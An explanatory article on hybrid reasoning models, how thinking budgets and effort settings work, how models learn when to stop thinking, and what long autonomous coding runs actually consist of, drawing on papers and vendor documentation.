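# Extended thinking in hybrid reasoning models and what long autonomous coding runs show

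## What are hybrid reasoning models, thinking budgets and autonomous coding runs?

A hybrid reasoning model is a large language model that can either answer a request at once or write out its reasoning first, using the same weights (the model's learned numbers) for both. A thinking budget is the number of tokens that a user requests or a system enforces for that reasoning. In an autonomous coding run, a model writes and tests software for hours or days with little human input, while a surrounding program carries out its commands and returns the results. A run in which a model "worked for 30 hours" consists of many such exchanges, not one thirty-hour thought, though readers can easily confuse the two. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) announced a hybrid model and a coding agent in a single post.

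### Why written working helps

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are usually parts of words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of the company's coding agent, describes tokens as integers that index into the model's vocabulary. Software converts the prompt into these integers, the model generates more of them one at a time, and software converts those back into text. The model generates each new token in one pass through the network, then uses the whole sequence so far, including that token, as input for the next pass.

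Almost all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed stack of layers and produce one token with each pass through the stack. In each pass, a transformer can work on all the tokens in front of it in parallel, but it can do only a limited number of steps in sequence, because results move only upward through the layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that the only way to get a result from the later layers back to the earlier ones is to write it down as a token and read it in again. A ten-token answer therefore gets ten passes if the model answers directly, and 5,010 if it first writes 5,000 tokens of working.

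In Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking* gives an example in which the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model writes that 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then that 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then that 147 = 7 × 21 + 0, and answers 21. Each division after the first uses the remainder from the one before, so the model has to do them in order. Larger numbers tend to need more divisions.

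Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) formalised this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* ("chain of thought" is the research name for written working). Without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many serial steps it can take. With T written steps, that limit rises to T. They also trained small transformers on four kinds of problem. Modular addition splits easily into parallel pieces, and shallow networks can do it without written steps. The other three, which include working out the combined effect of a series of shuffles, probably do not split that way. On those, networks without written steps needed great depth or failed, while networks with them succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

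The number of steps a model works through also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a transformer gains very little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but gains a clear new ability if it grows in proportion to the input length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is very roughly the difference between ten steps and a thousand.

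These results describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, and some rest on unproven but widely believed conjectures. They don't guarantee that a particular model uses its extra steps well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the serial operations between one token and the next in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence, which gives 11,662 at the longest sequence the model accepts. Doubling the sequence length adds only 20 steps to the bound, while writing one more token allows another pass with a bound of more than 11,000 steps.

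### One long chain or many

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A model can use more of it in two basic ways. In serial thinking, it extends a single chain of reasoning. In parallel sampling, it attempts the same question many times independently, and some procedure then picks an answer.

More serial thinking tends to improve accuracy, but each added token helps less. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling of tokens raised accuracy by about the same amount.

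The simplest way to choose among parallel samples is a majority vote. Another is to use a second model trained to score answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, gives results for both methods on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students. On average, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 samples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the 64-sample vote raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. A plausible explanation is that voting corrects mistakes that vary between samples, but not mistakes that most samples share.

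The benefit of sampling several attempts therefore depends heavily on how the final one is chosen. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025), a post in a newsletter on AI research, warned about a line on Anthropic's charts that shows how often at least one of N attempts was right. Nobody could achieve that score in use, because picking out the right attempt would require the answer key. Software is a partial exception, since a project's existing tests can rule out some bad attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Anthropic reported 63.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with one attempt per issue. It reported 70.3% when it sampled several attempts, discarded those that broke the project's visible tests and ranked the rest with a scoring model.

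The evidence is mixed on whether sequential or parallel reasoning makes better use of the same number of tokens. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on three reasoning benchmarks and found that chains which built on earlier attempts beat independent chains with a vote in 95.6% of configurations. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for long step-by-step execution. Voting among non-thinking samples, with as many tokens as the thinking model used, gained only a little and fell well short of thinking. However, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports that, in tests on three small models, prompting a single chain to keep going could lower accuracy, while parallel chains held it steady or raised it.

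These findings conflict less than they appear to, because "serial" means revising an earlier attempt in some of them and pushing a model to continue after it was ready to answer in others. The theory also suggests why the task should matter. A problem that needs a computation 64,000 steps long gets no help from running 64 chains of a thousand steps each, because no single chain is long enough. Parallel chains are faster, though, since they can run at the same time.

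### One model with two ways of answering

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025 and called it the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Interconnects likened the design to xAI's Grok 3, which also used one model for both thinking and general-purpose work. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, was a separate reasoning model built to work through a chain of thought. Customers who wanted a quick reply chose a different model, such as GPT-4o. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, customers could change a setting to make the same model answer directly or think first.

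When extended thinking is on, the model writes thinking tokens and then answer tokens in one continuous stream. Interconnects noted that the released product ran no search over alternatives. Developers could cap the thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000. Anthropic charged for thinking at the same rate as other output, $15 per million tokens, so a full 128,000 would have cost $1.92. The budget was only an upper limit, and in Anthropic's mathematics tests the model generally stopped before reaching it, a behavior it learned in training.

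Interconnects thought that putting both behaviours in one model simplified products and infrastructure but might reduce peak performance. It also guessed that judging how much to think is harder for a model that must also know how to answer without thinking. In 2025 Anthropic left much of that judgement to the user, but it has since moved most of it to the model. Its current documentation lists several models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on which users can no longer switch thinking off, though a model may still skip it for a simple request.

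### One turn of a coding agent

A coding agent is a model working in a loop with tools. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies and runs the tools, records what has happened, and controls when the run stops or restarts. Bolin's account of Codex, OpenAI's agent, follows one small job through this loop.

The user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools, the agent's permissions, the current folder and the user's request. The model thinks, then writes a tool call, which in this case is a request to run `cat README.md`, the command that prints the file. The model can't run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the file's text to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The model can now think about where the diagram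 belongs, request an edit, look at the result and correct it. Eventually it writes a message with no tool call, telling the user that the diagram is in place, and the harness returns control to the user. This whole process is one turn, and a turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet thought before its first tool call and then not again until the user's next message. The Claude 4 models introduced interleaved thinking, which also lets them think between tool calls. This is a large change for an agent, because the most useful time to reconsider a plan is often just after a test fails.

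The prompt also grows at every step because the harness sends the history with each query. If each of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the final history is 100,000 tokens long, but the inputs across all the calls total about five million. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by storing and reusing the results for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, though the history still takes up space in the context window.

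A context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once, including what it reads, its thinking and the rest of its output. For a long time, the standard size for Claude models was 200,000 tokens. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced a million-token window for those two models at ordinary prices. When the history approaches the limit, the harness can replace it with a shorter summary and carry on, which is known as compaction.

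In an early demonstration, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a basic memory, the screen of the game Pokémon Red and tools for pressing the buttons. The model kept playing through tens of thousands of interactions, far more than its context window could hold.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Reports on long runs use four measurements, and none of them converts into another without further assumptions.

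| Quantity | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens per answer | tokens | The working that a model writes for one response |
| Total tokens per run | tokens | All the text that passes through the model over a whole job |
| Run length | hours on the clock | How long the agent, or group of agents, worked |
| Skilled-human time | hours of human labour | How long a competent person would need for the same job |

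Thinking length is hard to observe because Anthropic's current models return at most a summary of their thinking. The company bills for the full length, so counting the words on the screen underestimates it. Total token counts depend on what the reporter includes. For example, the 100-call agent above processed five million input tokens if re-read history is counted, and far fewer otherwise.

Suppose a single model writes 50 tokens a second without a break for 30 hours, the length of one much-quoted coding run. Thirty hours is 108,000 seconds, so the model would write 5.4 million tokens, enough to fill 27 context windows of 200,000 tokens or 5.4 windows of a million. In real runs, waiting for programs to compile and tests to finish lowers the total, while using several agents at once raises it. Files and tool results also take up space in the context window. If they fill half of each 200,000-token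 window, the run needs 54 windows instead of 27.

At the same speed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would take about 43 minutes to use its largest thinking budget, 128,000 tokens. It would have to do this more than 42 times in a row to fill 30 hours, and a working agent stops to call a tool long before it uses that many tokens. A long run therefore consists of many periods of thinking, most of them probably short, with tool calls, test results and summaries in between.

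Skilled-human time describes the task rather than the machine. The evaluation organisation METR uses it to define a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon is not how long an agent can act on its own. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person eight hours may take an agent one or two. A 30-hour run also doesn't show that the agent did 30 hours of human work, since it may have spent the time making no progress. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the 50% horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace half the time.

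Many jobs that look long are not serial. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent on its twentieth context window has only what its summaries, its notes and the code itself preserve of those attempts.

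## How does a model learn when to think and when to stop?

Open reasoning models stop thinking when they produce an end-of-thinking token, so the length of the thinking isn't fixed in advance. Training changes how likely that token is at each point. Developers can also shorten or lengthen the thinking while the model runs, by inserting the token or blocking it.

### The end-of-thinking marker

At every step, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and software draws the next token from those probabilities. During thinking, the end-of-thinking marker is one of those tokens. Once the software draws it, the text that follows is the answer.

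If hₜ is the marker's probability at step t, the chance that the thinking runs past n tokens is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ). If h stayed at one in a thousand, thinking would last 1,000 tokens on average, and about 13.5% of attempts would run past 2,000. In a real model, h depends on the text so far. It is probably close to zero in the middle of a long division and much higher just after the model has checked its result. The length of the thinking can therefore vary widely between attempts at the same question.

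This learned stopping can fail. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of two 4-billion-parameter thinking models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B. On a noticeable share of prompts, they never produced the marker and filled the context window with reasoning instead of answering, so the testers cut every thinking model off at 32,000 tokens. The testers suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own attempts, since larger ones stopped much more reliably, but they don't claim to know the cause.

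### What the reward teaches

Closed laboratories publish little about how they train models when to think and when to stop. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues note in *s1* (2025) that OpenAI described the method behind o1 only as large-scale reinforcement learning. The rest of this section draws on open models, most of them far smaller than the leading products.

In reinforcement learning on final answers, the model attempts a problem several times, and a program compares each answer with the known solution. If three of eight attempts are right, training raises the probability of the tokens in those three and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other five. These tokens include the end-of-thinking marker, so the model can learn when to stop without anyone labeling the right place. For example, if attempts that stopped at the first result were mostly wrong, and attempts that checked the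 result first were mostly right, the marker becomes less likely straight after an unchecked result.

Alibaba's Qwen team used this kind of training for its Qwen3 models, with 3,995 problems. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 training steps.

A reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalise length, so it favours longer outputs wherever they improve accuracy. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without thinking, and gave it further reinforcement learning with thinking switched off. In that mode, its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 21.3% to 62.9%, while its average output grew from 4,520 tokens to 13,591. The word "wait", a rough sign of second thoughts, went from 447 appearances to 11,936. The model had started to reason at length in its visible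 answer because that earned reward.

Developers can put a price on length by subtracting a small amount for each token:

R = correct − λ × tokens

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per token. The table shows the calculation for two invented problems with λ = 0.00005, or 0.05 per thousand tokens.

| Problem and method | Tokens | Chance of a right answer | Average reward |
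|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, answered directly | 200 | 10% | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 |
| Hard, with thinking | 6,000 | 70% | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Easy, answered directly | 200 | 97% | 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96 |
| Easy, with thinking | 2,000 | 99% | 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 |

Thinking raises the reward on the hard problem and lowers it on the easy one, even though it makes a right answer more likely on both. It raises the reward whenever the gain in accuracy is larger than λ times the number of extra tokens. With λ above roughly 0.0001, thinking would lower the reward on the hard problem too, and with λ below roughly 0.00001, it would raise the reward on both. A problem that the model nearly always gets wrong is also best answered quickly. A length penalty therefore favours long thinking on problems that are hard but solvable for the model. The model has to identify these problems from the question and its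 own early working, because it isn't given its chance of success.

Even without an explicit length penalty, training limits how long each attempt can be, and an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer normally receives no reward. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in its ordinary thinking mode with a limit of 16,000 tokens, its average output on AIME fell from 16,847 tokens to 13,330 and its accuracy fell from 71.6% to 69.8%. The limit is a plausible cause of the shorter outputs, though they did not isolate its effect. *Budget Internalization* (2026) found that training under a fixed limit improves accuracy within that limit but loses the gains that longer thinking would otherwise bring. Making the trained model continue increased its token use but did not restore those gains.

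### Training a model to a requested length

A fixed λ builds one trade-off into the model. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a model to follow a length given in the prompt. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each of 40,000 mathematics problems, with a random target between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

R = correct − α × |requested length − actual length|

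With α set to 0.0003, a correct answer of exactly the requested length earns a reward of 1, a correct answer 1,000 tokens too long or too short earns 0.7, and a wrong answer of the right length earns 0. This gave the small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, an incentive to fill the requested length even when it could have finished sooner.

A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a ceiling. A correct answer earns a reward of 0.5 if the output is exactly at the ceiling, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer, within a range of 0 to 1. Because the reward changes gradually, a correct answer slightly over the limit still earns more than a wrong one. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the same base model trained with a 4,000-token context and no length control, while the exact version scored about one percentage point lower. L1-Max also needed up to half as many tokens as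 the exact version because it could finish easy problems early.

On mathematics, the average length came within about 3% of the request. On other subjects the error was 20–40%, and it was largest when the model was told to think at length about general-knowledge questions that hardly needed it. Aggarwal and Welleck computed this error from the average length over a dataset, so overshoots and undershoots partly cancel out, although the individual outputs they plotted also cluster near the target. The experiment shows that a model can learn to match its thinking to a requested length, at least up to a few thousand tokens, but it doesn't show how closely commercial models follow a requested budget.

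### Training both modes into one model

The Qwen3 report gives an unusually full account of how to build a hybrid. Its larger models went through four stages after their initial training on text:

1. **A cold start.** The team fine-tuned the model on a small set of long worked solutions. It left out questions that an older model could answer without working, so that the examples would show reasoning that was needed.
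2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning**, with the 3,995 checkable problems.
3. **Thinking mode fusion.** The team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. The model from stage 2 wrote the thinking examples itself, which helped to preserve what it had learned.
4. **General reinforcement learning** on more than 20 kinds of task, including following the user's choice of mode.

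In the third stage, a short flag in the user's message indicated whether the model should think. Examples without thinking still contained an empty thinking section. Developers can therefore switch thinking off by starting the model's turn with an empty, closed thinking section, and the model continues as if it had finished thinking.

The team also found that a model trained this way could answer from unfinished thinking, although no training stage had taught it to. When the thinking reached a limit, the software inserted a sentence stating that time was short and the model had to answer now, followed by the end-of-thinking marker. The model then answered from what it had worked out so far.

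Scores for Qwen3-32B after each stage show what the merger may have cost:

| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, thinking | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), thinking | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions), thinking | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| AIME 2024, no thinking | – | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| Switching modes on request | – | 88.7 | 98.9 |

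Scores on the hardest mathematics and coding tests fell by two or three points, while instruction following improved a great deal. The Qwen team guessed that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the trade-off. These figures can't separate the effect of adding a non-thinking mode from that of adding general tasks, so they are weak evidence that being a hybrid makes a model reason worse.

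In July 2025, three months after releasing Qwen3, the Qwen team dropped the hybrid design. It said it would train thinking and non-thinking models separately to get "the best quality possible", as quoted by Nebius (2025), a company that hosts open models. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal of the April approach. According to Interconnects, the convenience of serving one model didn't justify the technical difficulty of training a hybrid.

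Junyang Lin, a core contributor to Qwen3, still thinks merging the two modes was right in concept, but writes in *from reasoning to agentic thinking* that it is easier to describe than to do well and that "the hard part is data". A commentary on his essay, gu-log's *From 'Thinking' to 'Doing'* (2026), points out that many businesses only wanted quick, cheap and predictable answers, and that the merger was a burden for them. The July models' better scores don't settle how much merging had hurt performance, because the split wasn't the only change. Qwen says, for example, that the thinking-only model thinks for longer than its predecessor.

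DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, moved the other way. It first released V3 as a general model and R1 as a separate reasoning model, but Yang and colleagues list its later V3.1 as a hybrid. Qwen has since returned to switchable models as well. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compares five Qwen3.5 models and Qwen3.8-27B with thinking on and off, along with Google's Gemma 4. *Sanzaru* (2026) runs Qwen-3.8-Flash with thinking off, capped and uncapped. The 2025 split into separate models was never a general trend, and it now looks temporary for Qwen.

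### A few tokens do much of the switching

Yang and colleagues found that much of the effect of turning thinking off in Qwen3-8B comes from a few tokens at the start of the response. In thinking mode, the model nearly always opens with "Okay". In non-thinking mode, the response starts with an empty thinking section and a blank line. They also found that, as the model wrote, its attention to the opening tokens went mostly to "Okay" in thinking mode and to the blank line in non-thinking mode.

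Attention alone doesn't prove cause, so the researchers changed how the responses opened. When a response began with "Okay" and had no thinking section, the model scored 72.7% on AIME, about the same as the 71.6% in its normal thinking mode. When "Okay" followed an empty thinking section, the two cues conflicted, and the model scored 55.3%, compared with 21.3% in the plain non-thinking mode.

The trigger word comes from the training data. In another model, whose training examples began with "We need", the trigger was "We", which had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B. If a first word reliably preceded long reasoning in training, ordinary next-token prediction makes long reasoning likely to follow it.

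Yang and colleagues turned the conflicting cues into a method for medium-length thinking called Mid-Think. With it, Qwen3-14B scored 92.1% on a set of 500 competition problems, using 2,589 tokens on average. Cutting the thinking off at 5,000 tokens gave a similar score, 92.2%, but used 4,136 tokens on average. The method did less well on programming, where Qwen3-8B kept only about a third of the gain from full thinking. It also offers just one intermediate setting and works only for models whose trigger words someone has identified.

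Models not trained as hybrids behave similarly. In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) noticed that the shortest reasoning chains from a 7B distilled DeepSeek model (a smaller model trained on R1's output) tended to begin with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the first word to be "To" cut the length by a factor of 5.4 in that model and 3.3 in a 32B version, but accuracy fell to 60% and 68% of its former level, respectively.

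They also found a direction in the models' internal activations that separates quick chains of reasoning from deliberate ones. Adding a multiple of this direction at each step made the chains terser, and subtracting it made them more careful. On average, the terser chains were 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate than ordinary chains cut off at the same length.

Newer models still respond to small differences in the prompt. *S1Arena-MM* compared two setups that should be equivalent, the "thinking on" prompt with an empty thinking section and the "thinking off" prompt. For Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma models, the two prompts differed by a line or a flag, but accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the "thinking on" prompt and empty thinking section.

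### Stopping or prolonging the thinking from outside

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced with their model s1, intervenes while the model is thinking, whereas the methods described so far change the model or its opening words. To shorten the thinking, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker at a set length, optionally with the words "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker when the model is about to produce it and inserts "Wait" instead.

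In one example, the model has to count the r's in "raspberry". It goes through the letters, counts two and outputs the marker that ends its thinking. The software replaces the marker with "Wait", and the model rereads the question, recounts and answers three.

The s1 model learned to reason from only 1,000 worked examples. Forced continuation raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. A reply, *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025), argues that most of the apparent benefit comes from the other half of the method, cutting chains short. Doing so lowers accuracy, so a chart of accuracy against length slopes upwards even if thinking past the model's default length adds nothing.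 In the paper's tests, a fourth "Wait" helped s1 but a fifth hurt it.

Forcing a model to stop thinking reliably limits token use, but it can interrupt a calculation halfway. The problem is worse when the limit covers the whole output and leaves no room for an answer. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) capped Qwen3-8B's total output at 256 tokens on school-level mathematics problems. With thinking on, 98.6% of responses hit the cap and accuracy was 18.0%. With thinking off, accuracy was 87.5%. The few thinking responses that stopped by themselves were all correct, so the failures came mostly from being cut off.

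*Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) uses a more gradual cutoff. Its software raises the probability of the end-of-thinking marker when the thinking reaches about 95% of the budget, and forces it only at the limit.

Budget guidance steers the model toward a thinking budget throughout its reasoning. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, trained a small second network to read the main model's internal state and predict how much thinking remains after each possible next token. For each candidate token, the software multiplies the main model's probability by the predicted chance of finishing within the budget if that token comes next, then rescales the results to add up to one.

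Suppose a new paragraph could begin with "Wait" (probability 0.6) or "So" (0.4), and the predicted chances of finishing in time are 0.2 and 0.8, respectively. Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of finishing in time gives 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to 27% for "Wait" and 73% for "So". Li and colleagues make this adjustment only at the start of paragraphs, where the model's next step is usually most open. The adjustment added 0.6% to the running time of a 7B model.

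On the 2024 AIME, a 32B distilled DeepSeek model scored 56.7% with budget guidance and 40.0% with budget forcing, using about 2,900 thinking tokens in each case. The gap is only five problems, but guidance also scored higher in every other comparison across three models and four mathematics benchmarks. Even with guidance, shortening the chains lowered accuracy, since the same model scored 72.6% with its full 7,694 tokens.

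All these methods require someone to choose a length of thinking before seeing how the model does on the problem. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nogueira, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that instead ends the thinking once the model is certain enough of its answer. Every 1,000 tokens, the software prompts the model for a final answer based on its thinking so far and records the lowest probability among the answer's tokens. If the digits of a three-digit answer have probabilities of 0.999, 0.97 and 0.995, the certainty is 0.97. The model keeps thinking until the certainty passes a threshold such as 0.99.

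On the 2025 AIME, this rule lowered the accuracy of a 14B distilled DeepSeek model from 47.7% to 46.6% and saved more than two million tokens over 64 runs of the exam. That is just over 1,000 tokens for each of the 1,920 attempts, which each had a budget of 32,000. Looser thresholds saved more tokens but reduced accuracy slightly more. The method suits answers of a few digits, and it is harder to see what the equivalent would be for an essay or a software change. In these runs, the model's certainty also kept rising after the number of correct answers had levelled off, so greater certainty did not always mean greater accuracy.

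### Whether thinking length follows difficulty

If training worked perfectly, a model would think longer where that helps. Li and colleagues report average thinking lengths for three models that decided for themselves when to stop, so we can roughly check whether they do this. Accuracy is in brackets.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek distilled 32B | DeepSeek distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 4,613 (96.2%) | 2,226 (93.2%) | 2,598 (91.6%) |
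| AMC | 8,740 (91.6%) | 4,156 (77.1%) | 4,338 (78.3%) |
| OlympiadBench | 9,424 (71.7%) | 3,435 (61.9%) | 3,960 (56.9%) |
| AIME 2024 | 13,660 (73.3%) | 7,694 (72.6%) | 4,446 (36.7%) |

Every model thought least on the easiest benchmark and most on AIME. Between those extremes, the amount of thinking matched difficulty only loosely. Both DeepSeek models thought less on OlympiadBench than on AMC, although they got more of it wrong. The 7B model thought barely more on AIME than on AMC, although it solved fewer than half as many of the problems.

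The link is even weaker across subjects. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B averaged 16,847 tokens on AIME and 9,008 on GPQA, the set of hard science questions, yet it was less accurate on GPQA (60.9% against 71.6%). A plausible reason is that a question can be hard because it needs a long derivation or a fact the model doesn't have, and only the derivation calls for more steps.

Very long chains can also be a sign of failure. In the runs by Nogueira and colleagues, the 14B model's correct answers accumulated steadily up to about 10,000 tokens and then levelled off, with little gain beyond 25,000. Much of the longest thinking occurred on problems the model did not solve. A reward for correct answers alone does not discourage this, because a wrong answer scores the same after 30,000 tokens as after 300.

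## What do thinking budgets and effort settings control?

Developers who run an open model themselves can insert or block its end-of-thinking marker, while customers of a commercial model can only use the settings its maker offers. Anthropic has offered four such settings, and only the output limit is strict.

| Setting | What it covers | Span | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking budget | Thinking only | One request, or one turn with interleaved thinking | Target |
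| Output limit | Everything the model writes, including thinking | One request | Hard limit |
| Effort level | How thoroughly the model works | Usually one request | Guidance |
| Task budget | Everything the model writes, plus tool results | One agent turn | Advisory |

According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers have to set a thinking budget of at least 1,024 tokens, but the model may stop thinking well before it uses the full budget. Anthropic suggests starting near the minimum for simple tasks and at 16,000 or more for complex ones. Above 32,000, it recommends batch processing, because a single request can run long enough for the connection to time out.

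Thinking comes before the answer, so an output limit that is too low can cut the answer off or prevent it entirely. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests either raising the limit or lowering the effort level.

Current Claude models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one and start work without explaining its plan. Anthropic also warns that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Some of the tokens saved at low effort are therefore ones the model would have used to check its work.

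The same effort level can mean different things on different models. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and it recalibrated the levels for Sonnet 5.5. On Claude Opus 5, lowering effort reduces thinking but doesn't reliably shorten the visible text.

A task budget gives the model a running count of the tokens it has left, so it can pace itself and finish with a summary. Anthropic's *Task budgets* sets the minimum at 20,000 tokens. Claude may go over the budget if stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. The feature is in beta, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't support it.

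The thinking budget, the effort level and the task budget are all part of the model's prompt, so their effect depends on how the model has learned to respond to them. Changing one partway through a conversation also changes the prompt, which can stop the provider from reusing stored computation. In Anthropic's demonstration, the second request in a conversation reused 3,546 stored tokens, but the third, sent at low effort instead of medium, reused none. Several newer models let developers attach a change of effort to a single message, so the stored computation can still be reused.

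### One job under all four settings

Anthropic's documentation gives the example of an agent that audits a software project for security issues over three requests. In the first, Claude thinks, then asks to list the project's dependencies and check them for known vulnerabilities. In the second, it reads the result and asks to search the code for `eval`, a function that can run text as code. In the third, it reads the search results and writes its report. The task budget is 100,000 tokens. The table below includes Anthropic's figures and an output limit of 16,000 tokens, which is not part of Anthropic's example.

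| Request | New tool result | Tokens Claude writes | Left under output limit | Left in task budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5,000 | 11,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 12,000 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 81,000 |

The task budget counts each piece of text once, even though the harness sends the history again with every request. The whole audit uses 19,000 tokens of that budget. With the minimum budget of 20,000 tokens, the audit would finish with 1,000 left, and the countdown might lead Claude to write a shorter report.

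The output limit applies to each request separately, so a limit of 16,000 tokens would allow up to 48,000 tokens of output across the three requests. Tool results don't count toward it because they are input. A limit of 4,096 would have stopped the first request before Claude finished its tool call.

A thinking budget of 8,000 tokens would limit only the thinking, not the 6,000-token report. With a manual budget, Claude Opus 4.6 can't think between tool calls, but on Opus 4.5 developers can turn on interleaved thinking, and one budget then covers all the thinking in the turn. Hardly any Claude models accept both a thinking budget and a task budget, so developers usually have to choose one.

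The effort level could change the audit itself. At low effort, Claude might combine both commands into one tool call, which would do the audit little harm. It might also skip the code search and miss a vulnerability. Either change would use fewer tokens.

### Asking for a length and enforcing one

A user can also ask for a certain amount of thinking in the prompt. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested how well this works on two open Qwen3 models. The prompts asked for 256, 512 or 1,024 thinking tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and Verma repeated the test with five random seeds. The error in the table is (actual − requested) / requested.

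| Model | Requested | Actual average | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B went over the requested length on 82.5% of problems when asked for 256 tokens, but on only 15.7% when asked for 1,024. Verma concludes that both models moved toward a length set by the problem rather than by the request. Asking for four times as many tokens did make the smaller model think about 1.7 times as long and the larger one about 1.4 times as long, but that effect is too weak for anyone who needs to control costs.

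Accuracy stayed flat, and Verma attributes the differences to random variation between seeds. Both models already solved about 90% or more of these problems at the smallest request, so the test is weak evidence of how a larger budget would affect harder ones. It also doesn't rule out controlling length through prompts, since L1 learned to follow such requests closely on mathematics.

In a separate experiment, Verma enforced the 256-token limit by capping Qwen3-8B's total output with thinking on. On average, the model spent all 256 tokens on thinking and wrote no answer, and its accuracy was 8.4%. Only asking for 256 tokens had produced 433 tokens and an accuracy of 92.0%.

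A low cap can also make a model look much worse than it is. With thinking off, raising the cap from 8 to 1,024 tokens increased Qwen3-8B's score on the same benchmark from 0.08% to 93.18%. The share of responses that hit the cap fell from 100% to 0.2%.

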